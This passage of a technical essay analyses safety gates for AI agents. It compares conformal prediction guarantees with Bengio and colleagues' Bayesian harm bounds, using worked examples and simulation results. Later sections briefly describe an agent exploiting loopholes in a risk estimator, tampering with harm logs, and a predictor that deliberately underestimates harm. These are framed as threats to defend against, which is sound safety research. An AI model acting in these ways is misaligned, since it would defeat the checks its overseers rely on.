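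A yes-or-no outcome violates the condition on jumps because it allows only two possible scores in each situation. The constant c_x is also unspecified, and the probability still averages over calibration sets. The theorem is therefore useful for finding the cause of an error, but it can't provide a number to compare with a gate's limit.

In the response-time example, the score is the distance from zero, and we assume an upper limit on how far response times can change so that the score is bounded. The model never changes, so the score-estimation error is zero. The calibration error is also zero if the log is unlimited. The 90% quantile of the score is 1.64 in the predictable situation, 4.93 in the uncertain one and 3.85 overall. The gaps between the overall quantile and those for each situation are due entirely to mismatch, and they account for the whole coverage error of ten percentage points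 in each situation.

### What a better posterior can fix

Training on more data reduces the score-estimation error, which is the gap between the learned score and its ideal version. It doesn't reduce the calibration error, which depends on the number of calibration cases. Whether it reduces the mismatch depends on the theories in the prior.

Suppose the prior gives 1% to the theory with two standard deviations and 99% to the theory with one. A single change of 5 milliseconds in the uncertain situation is about 22,000 times as probable under the first theory, so observing one moves the odds on that theory from 99 to 1 against to about 225 to 1 in favour. With a suitable score, the mismatch then almost disappears. If the prior instead gives the first theory zero probability, its probability stays at zero however much data arrives. The posterior concentrates on the best remaining theory, and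 the mismatch stays.

One can also define s* as the score under the true distribution. The mismatch is then zero for a suitable score, but the wrong model's score-estimation error never vanishes. Min and colleagues use this convention for methods that learn the outcome's distribution. Their rates for several methods from earlier sections follow, ignoring constants and logarithms, where h is the bandwidth and d is the number of features.

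| Method | Score estimation | Calibration | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights with an adjusted level | 1/√(nh^d) + h | 1/√n | 0 |
| Local weights with a random centre | 0 | 1/√(nh^d) | h |
| Score from the predicted cumulative probability | error of the trained model | 1/√n | 0 |
| Quantile regression on m chosen features | (m/n)^(1/3) | 1/√n | √Δ |

In the last row, Δ measures how much worse the best threshold function built from the chosen features performs than the true quantile. The bound in this row applies to the error averaged over situations. A method's entries are all small only if it has either a good model or features and neighbours that carry the missing information.

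Min and colleagues also measured the errors directly by simulating outcomes whose noise depended on ten features in three ways. They used 1,000 training cases, 500 calibration cases and a 90% target. Because they knew the true distribution, they could compute coverage at each of 500 test situations. The figures below are coverage's average distances from 90%, in percentage points, over 50 repetitions.

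| Noise pattern | Single threshold | Linear quantile regression | Quantile random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Second | 6.2 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Third | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Overall coverage was between 89.9% and 90.7% in every cell, so it didn't reveal these differences. Linear quantile regression adapts its threshold to the situation, but it did no better than a single threshold because the noise depended on the absolute size of each feature, and a straight line can't rise on both sides of zero. The random forest could follow that shape and halved the error for the second and third patterns, but none of the tested methods reduced it much for the first.

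### Repairing coverage without repairing the model

Smoothness allows a stronger correction. Ohn studies highest-density sets, the smallest sets with the required coverage in each situation, and asks how fast their coverage can become equal across situations as data accumulate.

When the model's density is slightly wrong, the single threshold in HPD-split, the probability-based method from the previous section, removes the average error but leaves the variation around it. If R(x) is the true probability of the ideal set at x minus the probability the model assigns to it, the coverage error at x is approximately R(x) minus the average of R over all situations. Suppose the standard deviations in the two situations are 1 and 1.1, and the model uses 1 for both. The ideal 90% set in the second situation is ±1.81, to which the model assigns 93.0%, so R is −3.0 points there. R is zero in the first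 situation, so its average is −1.5 points. The approximation therefore predicts coverage of 91.5% in the first situation and 88.5% in the second. The exact figures are 91.6% and 88.4%.

Ohn proposes a two-stage calibration that removes most of this variation:

1. Fit a density on the first part of the data. At a situation x, it ranks the possible outcomes, and this ranking defines a series of nested candidate sets.
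2. In the second part, find cases near x and count how many of their outcomes fall in each candidate set at x. This estimates the true coverage of each set there.
3. Use the estimated coverage as the conformity score, and set the threshold on the third part.

With the model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, the candidate sets are intervals around zero. Neighbouring cases in the uncertain situation show that ±1.64 covers only 42% of outcomes and ±4.93 covers 90%, so the method can pick the right interval even though the model is wrong. But a wrong model can make the sets larger than necessary. If outcomes fall in two separate clusters and the model assumes one normal distribution, the set may include the empty space between them.

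The theorem says that the largest coverage error over a region of situations is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d)).

Here β, which must be at least 1, measures how smoothly the outcome's density changes and is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. The bound holds with all the data fixed, as a harm bound must. It also requires that situations occur with some minimum density throughout the region and slightly beyond it, and that the candidate sets' coverage can take any value between 0 and 1. A prediction of harm or no harm fails the coverage condition, so a company would again have to predict a continuous quantity.

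Ohn proves that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, unless it accepts sets much larger than the ideal ones. The exception is necessary because one could divide the range of outcomes into tiny cells and include 90% of each, which gives nearly 90% coverage under any smooth density without looking at the data. This set would be useless because it would spread over the whole range.

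Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the coverage error takes 2^(2 + d/β) times as much data. The formula is the same as for local weights, except that β can be above 1.

| Features (d) | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 11 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times | 16 times |
| 20 | 4.2 million times | 4,096 times | 64 times |

Extra smoothness helps a lot, but it is an assumption about the world that the company has to defend. When one stray space can change a command's risk, the risk doesn't satisfy even the first column's smoothness assumption unless the constant is enormous.

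HPD-split's error can shrink even more slowly as the data grows. With a standard local estimate of the density, the rate depends on the number of features plus the number of outcome variables. For three features, five outcome variables and β = 2, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 11 times for two-stage calibration.

Ohn ran simulations with three features, using 4,000 cases for the earlier steps and 1,000 for calibration, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. He computed the true coverage at 20 situations by simulating 20,000 outcomes for each. The target coverage was 90%, and the errors below are in percentage points.

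| Outcome | Density estimate | HPD-split | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 2 variables | Neural network | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Normal, 5 variables | Neural network | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Normal, 5 variables | Constant within blocks of situations | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Four clusters, 5 variables | Neural network | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Four clusters, 5 variables | Local polynomial | 7.1 | 2.8 |

Overall coverage was within one point of 90% in every row. Two-stage calibration had about the same error whichever density estimate it used, while HPD-split's error depended heavily on the model. HPD-split did better when the model was good, because it doesn't have to estimate coverage from a limited number of neighbours. A company that can't tell whether its model is good has a reason to prefer the two-stage method, as long as it has enough similar cases.

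### Experiments with Bayesian models

Most experiments that combine Bayesian models with conformal prediction report only average coverage and the size of the sets. *CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) follows a design that Fong and Holmes used in 2021 to compare conformal Bayes with ordinary Bayesian intervals. Both studies repeatedly split the data into training and test cases and count how often the intervals contain the test outcomes.

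Conformal Bayesian model averaging is meant for an analyst who has several models and doesn't know which is right. The conformity score of each candidate outcome is its predictive density averaged over the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. As in conformal Bayes, the candidate outcome is included in the data used to compute the weights, so marginal coverage holds. If one of the models is true, its weight approaches 1, and the average size of the prediction sets approaches that of conformal Bayes with the true model.

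Bhagwat and colleagues tested this with an 80% target and 50 repetitions in each of three settings.

The first experiment had a quadratic curve and three candidate models, one of them correct. With 100 cases, 60 of them for training, model averaging had 80.0% coverage and an average length of 0.535. Conformal Bayes with the correct model had 80.1% and 0.534, so not knowing which model was correct made almost no difference to coverage or length.

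In the second setting, none of the 11 candidate models was exactly right, and the noise grew with the single feature X. These are the results for 100 cases.

| Method | Average coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian intervals, single models | 83.0–85.8% | 3.04–3.49 |
| Bayesian intervals, averaged models | 83.1% | 3.12 |
| Conformal Bayes, single models | 79.4–80.6% | 2.67–2.71 |
| Conformal Bayes, averaged models | 79.2% | 2.63 |

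Conformal calibration corrected the excess coverage of the Bayesian intervals and made them shorter. Averaging the models produced intervals only 0.03 shorter than those of the best single model. The standard error of each mean length was about 0.09, although comparing the methods on the same data would be more precise than those errors suggest.

The third setting used samples of 50 to 150 districts from a dataset of California house prices, and four models with two features each. Conformal Bayes again met the target on average. With 150 districts, model averaging gave the shortest intervals, and combining the models' separate intervals by majority vote gave intervals about 15% longer.

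None of these results shows coverage in a particular situation, which can differ greatly from the average. In the second setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 + X, where X had an exponential distribution with mean 1. Suppose the fitted models assumed constant noise, as ordinary regression does, and their intervals were centred correctly and had a constant length of 2.63. Average coverage would be about 80%, in line with what the experiment found, but coverage would be at least 99% for X below 0.5, only 34% at X = 3, and even lower for the 5% of cases with X above 3.

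Averaging models doesn't solve this problem if they all make the same mistake. Bhagwat and colleagues note that when the true model isn't among the candidates, the weights concentrate on the candidate closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts, on average, than the truth. Because this is an average, the closest candidate can still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

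### Calibrating a set of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that all remain plausible. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be an interval of probabilities, such as a risk of harm between 0.1% and 2%. A gate could block any command whose upper risk estimate exceeds its limit. A credal set seems closer to what a gate needs than a set of outcomes.

Conformal prediction can calibrate such intervals if the true probability is known for each calibration case. For example, the company could run each of 1,000 commands many times on copies of the machines and treat the observed harm rate as the true probability. Each command's score is the distance between the model's estimate and that rate. The usual threshold then determines how far the interval extends around the estimate for a new command.

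By the same ranking argument, the interval for α = 0.05 contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, on average over situations. Suppose the model estimates a 0.1% risk for every command in the server example. That estimate is exactly right for the 99% of commands that are routine, so with a large log the threshold is zero and the interval is just 0.1%. The interval is then correct more often than the guarantee requires, even though it is wrong for every unusual command, each of which has a 90% risk.

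Without repeated runs, the company has only one yes-or-no outcome per situation. If it also makes no assumptions, Barber's minimum lengths from the third section apply, whether one calls the result a credal set or a confidence interval.

### How to look for local failures

Worst-slab coverage is one way to find situations where calibration has failed. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the features lies between two values. The method tries many weighted sums and many ranges, considers only slabs that hold at least a minimum share of the cases, and reports the lowest coverage it finds. Because the lowest of many noisy estimates will look bad by chance, one should choose the slab on one part of the data and measure its coverage on another.

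Because each slab must hold a minimum share of cases, the test can't measure coverage separately for a smaller group. In the server example, suppose the minimum is 10%, and the worst slab contains all the unusual commands along with nine times as many routine ones. Its miss rate is (0.9 + 9 × 0.001)/10, or about 9.1%. This is clearly worse than the overall rate of 1%, so the test detects a problem. But it gives a coverage of 91% for the whole slab, while the unusual commands in it have a coverage of only 10%. Slabs can also miss failures confined to a small pocket or a curved region.

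A more flexible test treats evaluating conditional coverage as a classification task, an idea Min and colleagues attribute to Braun and colleagues (2025). One labels each held-out case as covered or missed and trains a classifier to predict the label from x. If coverage is 90% in every situation, no classifier can do better in the long run than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage. A classifier that does better on fresh cases has therefore found a pattern in the misses.

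With the wrong response-time model, always predicting 90% gives an average log loss of 0.325. A classifier that distinguished the two situations would predict 99.99% in one and 80% in the other, which would lower the loss to 0.251. A few thousand cases would be enough to detect this difference.

Min and colleagues use a related test to choose between methods. For each candidate method, they use neighbouring cases to estimate whether the miss rate differs from α, then select the method with the smallest overall discrepancy. This selection doesn't need a separate held-out set, and it keeps marginal coverage because it includes the new case and treats it like the others.

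Passing any of these tests shows only that one search found no pattern in one sample. Suppose a kind of command makes up one in 10,000 situations and the method's sets always miss the outcome. A held-out sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such command. If the sample contains five commands of another rare kind and the sets cover all five outcomes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for that kind is still 45%. A classifier has even less evidence to use, because it must first learn from the sample that the five cases belong together.

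The simulations by Min and colleagues and by Ohn avoided this problem because the researchers could compute the true coverage at any x. A company can do that only for situations it can repeat many times.

### Situations missing from the calibration data

Reweighting can correct for some differences between the log and later use. In another experiment, Min and colleagues made the test features 20% more spread out than the calibration features. Overall coverage of five methods that adapt to the situation fell to between 81% and 90%, depending on the method and the noise. Coverage returned to between 89% and 91% when they weighted each calibration case by how common its situation was in the test data relative to the calibration data. This correction requires knowing these ratios, and it can't account for a situation that never occurs in calibration, because the ratio is not finite and there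 are no cases to reweight.

Two-stage calibration also fails when a situation has no neighbours in the log, because it has no outcomes to count. Such a situation never appears in a held-out sample from the same log either, so no diagnostic test can reveal a problem with it. The threshold from other situations still applies, but the model's prediction depends on its theories' assumptions about cases nobody has observed.

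For two theories θ₁ and θ₂, Bayes' rule gives

π(θ₁ | D) / π(θ₂ | D) = [ π(θ₁) / π(θ₂) ] · [ P(D | θ₁) / P(D | θ₂) ].

If the theories give the same probability to everything in the log and differ only about unobserved cases, the last factor is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however large the log is.

Suppose the log contains no deletion of a last copy, and two companies use models that agree on every logged command. For the proposed deletion of the old backups, one model estimates a 0.5% probability of harm and the other 20%, because their priors differ on how likely the directory is to hold the only copy. Both models give the same calibration scores, so both companies' gates have the same threshold, for example the 0.85 from the first section's table. In the first gate, "harm" scores 0.995 and is excluded from the prediction set, so the gate allows the deletion. In the second,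 "harm" scores 0.80 and is included, so the gate refuses. Both gates have the same marginal guarantee and the same record on every test, and the log can't show which one is right.

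## How does a harm bound taken directly from a Bayesian posterior compare?

The two companies in the previous section decided differently about the old backups because each model averaged over its theories and the models had different priors. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. They prove that, under certain conditions, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action an agent could propose.

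Their bounds come from the same line of research as Scientist AI, which the non-profit LawZero is developing under Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over theories of the world. The predictor is meant to be non-agentic, which means that it estimates the consequences of actions but doesn't choose its answers to bring any of them about. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, a separate layer would compare the predicted harms with safety thresholds before letting the patch run (*AI Safety*, 2026).

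Scientist AI was still in development in September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for a programme that Dalrymple launched at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for formal verification. The programme now considers international agreement on such gates less likely and is focusing first on cybersecurity, but it still wants its tools to express upper bounds on the probability of harm.

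### A cautious theory for independent data

Suppose three theories about a proposed deletion remain after the model has learned from the log.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directory is an ordinary old backup | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Another service may still use it | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| It may hold the only copy | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The products add up to the posterior predictive probability of harm, about 0.017. The first bound instead uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the third theory, so the bound is 0.6.

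The guarantee for this bound requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution. The true theory θ* must also be one of a countable list of distinct theories and have a prior above zero. As data accumulate, the posterior on θ* then approaches 1, so from some point on it is higher than the posterior on any other theory. Write h(x, θ) for the probability of harm in situation x under theory θ, and θ̃ for the theory with the largest product. From that point on,

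π(θ* | D) · h(x, θ̃) ≥ π(θ̃ | D) · h(x, θ̃) ≥ π(θ* | D) · h(x, θ*).

The first inequality holds because θ* has the highest posterior, and the second because θ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by π(θ* | D) gives h(x, θ̃) ≥ h(x, θ*), so the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least the true probability. The bound starts to hold at the same point for every x, because the posterior doesn't depend on x.

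The company can't tell from the theorem when that point comes, or from the log whether it has passed. Before then, the bound can be too low. If a fourth theory were true, with a posterior of 0.001 and a 0.9 probability of harm, the product of the two would be only 0.0009, and the bound would still be 0.6.

Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory against a rival, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Learning can be slow when the two theories differ only in rare situations. Suppose one command in 10,000 is of a kind whose true risk of harm is 50%, while a rival theory puts that risk at 0.1% and starts with odds of 999 to 1 in its favour. The odds would become even after about 25,000 commands, on average. Two or three of those would be of the dangerous kind, so the company would probably learn the true risk by suffering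 the harm.

### A cutoff for dependent data

An agent's commands aren't independent, since each one can depend on the results of earlier ones. The second bound allows for this. It keeps every theory with a posterior of at least γ and takes the highest probability of harm among them:

b(x) = max of h(x, θ) over all theories θ with π(θ | D) ≥ γ.

(The published version compares each posterior with γ times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. This keeps slightly more theories and always keeps at least one.)

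If γ is below δ · π(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(H = 1 | x) ≤ b(x) at all times and in all situations x.

Rearranging the condition shows that the true theory's prior must be above γ/δ. The results below are for the three theories, with δ = 0.1 and two cutoffs.

| γ | Theories kept | Harm bound | Prior the true theory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | first two | 0.05 | above 0.5 |
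| 0.01 | all three | 0.6 | above 0.1 |

Only one theory can have a prior above 0.5. At γ = 0.05, the guarantee therefore applies only if the company considered the true theory more likely than not before it saw any data. If the third theory is true, the bound of 0.05 is too low by a factor of 12. At γ = 0.01, up to nine theories could have a large enough prior. If the company started with a million equally probable theories, γ would have to be below one in ten million for the guarantee to apply.

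Lowering δ also requires a lower cutoff. The 10% in this example is the chance that the bound fails at least once during the gate's life. To reduce that chance to one in a million, with a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, the company would need γ below one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound without a cutoff, which divides the largest product by δ · π(θ*). With a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, the bound is 0.012/0.01, or 120%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

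### Why the true theory stays above the cutoff

The proof tracks W = 1/π(θ* | D), which grows when the data make the true theory θ* look less plausible. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1, so W = 10. The next command has a 60% chance of doing harm under the true theory and a 1% chance under the other theories taken together.

| Outcome | True probability | New posterior on the true theory | New W |
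|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 60% | 87% | 1.15 |
| No harm | 40% | 4.3% | 23.3 |

The average of the new values is 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 × 23.3, which is 10 again. A misleading outcome can make the true theory look much less plausible, but W doesn't rise on average. Bayes' rule shows why. For a next observation z, the expected new value of W is

Σ P(z | θ*, D) · [ Σ π(θ | D) · P(z | θ, D) ] / [ π(θ* | D) · P(z | θ*, D) ],

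where the outer sum runs over the observations that are possible under θ*, and the inner one over the theories. The two factors P(z | θ*, D) cancel. What remains is a sum of probabilities that is at most 1, divided by π(θ* | D), so the expected value is at most the current W.

A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with £10 and plays only fair games without borrowing has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £100. Likewise, if the true theory has a prior of 0.1, then W starts at 10 and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 100, which happens when the theory's posterior falls to 0.01.

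In general, the posterior on θ* stays above δ · π(θ*), and therefore above γ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The true theory is then always among those included in the bound, so the highest probability of harm among them is at least the true probability.

Because the situation x enters only in this last step, an agent can search through 50 candidates, or submit 100 versions of a command, without invalidating the bound. None of the conformal guarantees allowed for such a search. However, the bound is on the risk given the information available to the gate, so if the agent has private information, the theories must account for what can be inferred from its choice of action.

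The limit on how far the posterior can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and assigns the first observation probability 0.1, while its only rival assigns it probability 1. If both theories give the same probabilities for everything afterwards, there is a 10% chance that the posterior on the true theory drops to 1.1% and stays there forever.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

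The impossibility theorem concerns methods that are valid for every possible distribution, but this bound is valid only if the truth is one of the theories with a prior above γ/δ. There are always fewer than δ/γ such theories.

Someone could try to include the theorem's hidden exceptions in the prior. Suppose an agent might run any of 1,000 new commands. An ordinary theory, with a prior of 0.9, makes them all harmless. Each of 1,000 other theories makes a different command certain to do harm and has a prior of 0.0001. The log contains none of these commands, so it provides no evidence for one theory over another.

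At γ = 0.001, only the ordinary theory is above the cutoff, and the gate allows all 1,000 commands. But if one of the exception theories is true, the guarantee doesn't apply, because at δ = 0.1 it requires the true theory to have a prior above 0.01. The guarantee covers the exceptions only if γ is below 0.00001, but then all 1,000 exception theories are above the cutoff and the bound is 100% for every command.

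### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulated game with ten possible actions, or arms. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those marked yes. The actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. For up to 25 steps, the agent chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

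There are 1,024 possible hidden lists. The agent starts by treating them all as equally probable and updates after each reward. The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocked any arm with an estimated risk above a set limit:

- The first used the cautious theory from the bound for independent data, although the data here weren't independent.
- The second used the cutoff bound, with different values of γ.
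- The third used the posterior predictive probability of harm.
- The fourth cheated by using the true probability of harm.

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many at a limit of 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion, so even a perfect harm estimate doesn't help if the limit is too high for the number of actions.

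The posterior predictive guardrail had no explosions at low limits and many at higher ones. Reward was usually lower than with the cheating guardrail. Results for the cutoff bound depended heavily on γ. With γ near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With γ near 1, it rarely blocked an arm, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse. The guardrail with the cautious theory was about as restrictive as the cutoff bound with a low γ.

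Another test measured how often the cutoff bound was at least as high as the true risk. The agent chose all arms equally often, and episodes continued without blocked actions or explosions. For large γ, the bound was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. Yet it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The overall rate was high because of the safer arms, whose small risks are easy to overestimate.

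Marginal coverage can mislead in the same way. The effect would be worse with a reward-seeking agent, because it prefers the dangerous arms. None of this contradicts the theorem. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at δ = 0.1 needs γ below about 0.0001, and for γ above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to choose γ by checking how often the bound is right overall.

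The game also favoured the method, because the true theory was always on the list and 1,024 theories are few enough to compute the posterior exactly.

### Comparison with conformal guarantees

| | Conformal prediction | Bayesian bound with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases | The true theory has a prior above γ/δ, and the posterior is exact |
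| What it limits | How often prediction sets miss the outcome | The probability of harm |
| Where it holds | On average over situations, or within chosen groups | In every situation at once, with probability 1 − δ |
| If an agent searches for an action | The guarantee can fail | The guarantee still holds |
| If the model is poor | Average coverage still holds | The bound can be too low |
| Can data test it? | Yes, for averages over enough cases | Only in part |
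| Typical cost | Rare dangerous actions can pass | Many safe actions may not pass |

In the server example, a conformal gate could allow the 100 unusual commands. A gate with the Bayesian bound would refuse them if at least one theory above the cutoff gave them a high risk. It could allow the routine commands if every theory above the cutoff gave them a low risk. But if no theory included the danger, the gate would allow all 10,000 commands, and the company would have no guarantee, not even on average.

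The assumptions also differ in how far a company can check them. It can measure coverage on new cases and randomise which logged commands it uses for calibration, but it can't check whether the true theory had a prior above γ/δ, because that would require knowing which theory is true.

The Bayesian guarantee is stronger than the one for credible sets because it holds separately under each theory with a large enough prior probability. The guarantee for credible sets holds only on average over the prior, so good results under one theory can make up for bad results under another.

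### What calibration would add

Outcomes can still show that a bound is wrong. Suppose a gate has allowed 3,000 commands, each with a harm bound of at most 0.1%. If all the bounds are valid, at most three commands should do harm on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.1%. Ten harmful commands would be strong evidence that the true theory is missing or that the computed posterior is inaccurate.

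The check tests only the average over allowed commands, so three harmful commands would be unremarkable even if all three were deletions during a migration and every such deletion does harm.

The company could also treat the harm bound as a score and calibrate a clearance threshold on logged harmful commands, as in the experiment with the pouring robot. This would limit the false-clearance rate even if the true theory were missing, provided new harmful proposals are exchangeable with the logged ones. The calibrated threshold shouldn't replace the original limit, though, because if calibration gave a threshold of 0.3, the gate would allow commands with a harm bound of 30%.

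It would be safer to let a command pass only if its harm bound is both within the limit and below the calibrated threshold. Each guarantee then holds under its own assumptions. But calibration corrects a wrong model only on average, so it can't make an incorrect bound valid for the particular command the agent has proposed.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose half of all commands of a certain kind do harm, but the model has only two theories, with risks of 10% and 90% and equal priors. Each harmless outcome multiplies the odds on the 10% theory by 9, and each harmful outcome divides them by 9. Since both outcomes are equally likely, the odds move up and down without settling. Whenever harmless outcomes outnumber harmful ones by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favor of the 10% theory. At γ = 0.01, the 90% theory is then below the cutoff, so the harm bound is 10%, a fifth of the true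 risk. With unlimited data, this happens infinitely often.

Bengio and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the posterior needn't converge when the truth has zero prior probability. They point out that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. That doesn't help here because both theories are equally close.

*Safety from Honesty* offers another answer by allowing theories that use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. The prior could give every such theory some probability while favouring short descriptions. The true theory would then plausibly have a prior above zero, but the cutoff bound requires a prior above γ/δ.

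If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so at δ = 0.1, γ must be below 10⁻³⁰². A large log could still rule out theories that predict it badly. But a theory that differs from the true one only on one untried command might need just 50 more bits. Its posterior would stay at about 10⁻¹⁵ times that of the true theory, far above the cutoff, so the bound for that command could be 100%. A prior broad enough to include the truth therefore tends to make the bound useless for new actions.

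Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, much as people imagine what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world. Such bounds might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything, but they leave finding them as an open problem.

Records of harm raise a related difficulty, because one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the log records it. While the log is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough γ the bound includes both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the gate can block an agent's first attempt to tamper. But once tampering has succeeded, the log fits the second theory better, and the bound may no longer account for real harm.

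### Approximate posteriors

No one can compute an exact posterior over theories that cover everything an agent might affect. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate it quickly, possibly together with random sampling. They note that finding all the theories above a cutoff is much harder than just approximating the posterior.

Small errors in estimating the posterior can change the bound a great deal. In the three-theory example, if the estimated posterior for the third theory is 0.009 instead of 0.02, the bound at γ = 0.01 drops from 0.6 to 0.05. Drawing 100 theories at random from the exact posterior would miss the third theory 13% of the time, and the bound would again drop to 0.05.

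*Safety from Honesty* claims accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computation, and recommends safety margins and abstention until then. It defines a failure of "epistemic caution" as a confident prediction that the exact posterior doesn't support. For example, the predictor might give harm a probability below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. The paper shows that the fraction of queries in use that produce such failures goes to zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all of those queries, so the assumption already contains most of the result.

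Overconfident answers to rare queries can remain after any finite amount of training. Approximating the posterior therefore turns a bound that holds in every situation into one that holds only on average over situations. An agent that searches for commands with low estimated risk may find the ones whose risk is underestimated. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

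The main safety theorem in *Safety from Honesty* addresses a different danger, that the predictor might steer events by underestimating harm in a coordinated way. It bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar scores on the training objective. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

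This is a reasonable argument against deliberate deception, but it depends on premises that no one has yet tested on a working system. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, and it measures safety relative to the posterior, not the real world. If the posterior gives too little weight to the possibility that a directory holds the only copy, the theorem doesn't protect the directory. The proposed guardrail also relies on the predictor's estimate of the posterior average (0.017 in the three-theory example), not on the most cautious plausible theory.

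### The cost of caution

Even if the posterior is exact and includes the true theory, the bound may be far too high. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the model evidence about actions that the gate would otherwise block.

One demonstration can greatly reduce the harm bound. Suppose the three theories concern a kind of deletion, and a mentor carries out one such deletion without harm. The posterior on the third theory falls from 2% to 0.8%, which is below the cutoff at γ = 0.01, so the harm bound for the next deletion drops from 0.6 to 0.05. That may be a welcome correction, but a deletion with a 60% risk would also turn out harmless 40% of the time. The guarantee accounts for that chance only if the third theory had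 a prior above 0.1.

For the old backups, suppose all the risk in the two companies' models comes from the theory that the directory holds the only copy. That theory's posterior probability is 0.5% at the first company and 20% at the second. With γ = 0.001, both gates have a harm bound of 100% and refuse the deletion, so the difference between the priors no longer matters. But if the first company's probabilities are right, 199 out of 200 refusals in cases like this one block a harmless deletion.
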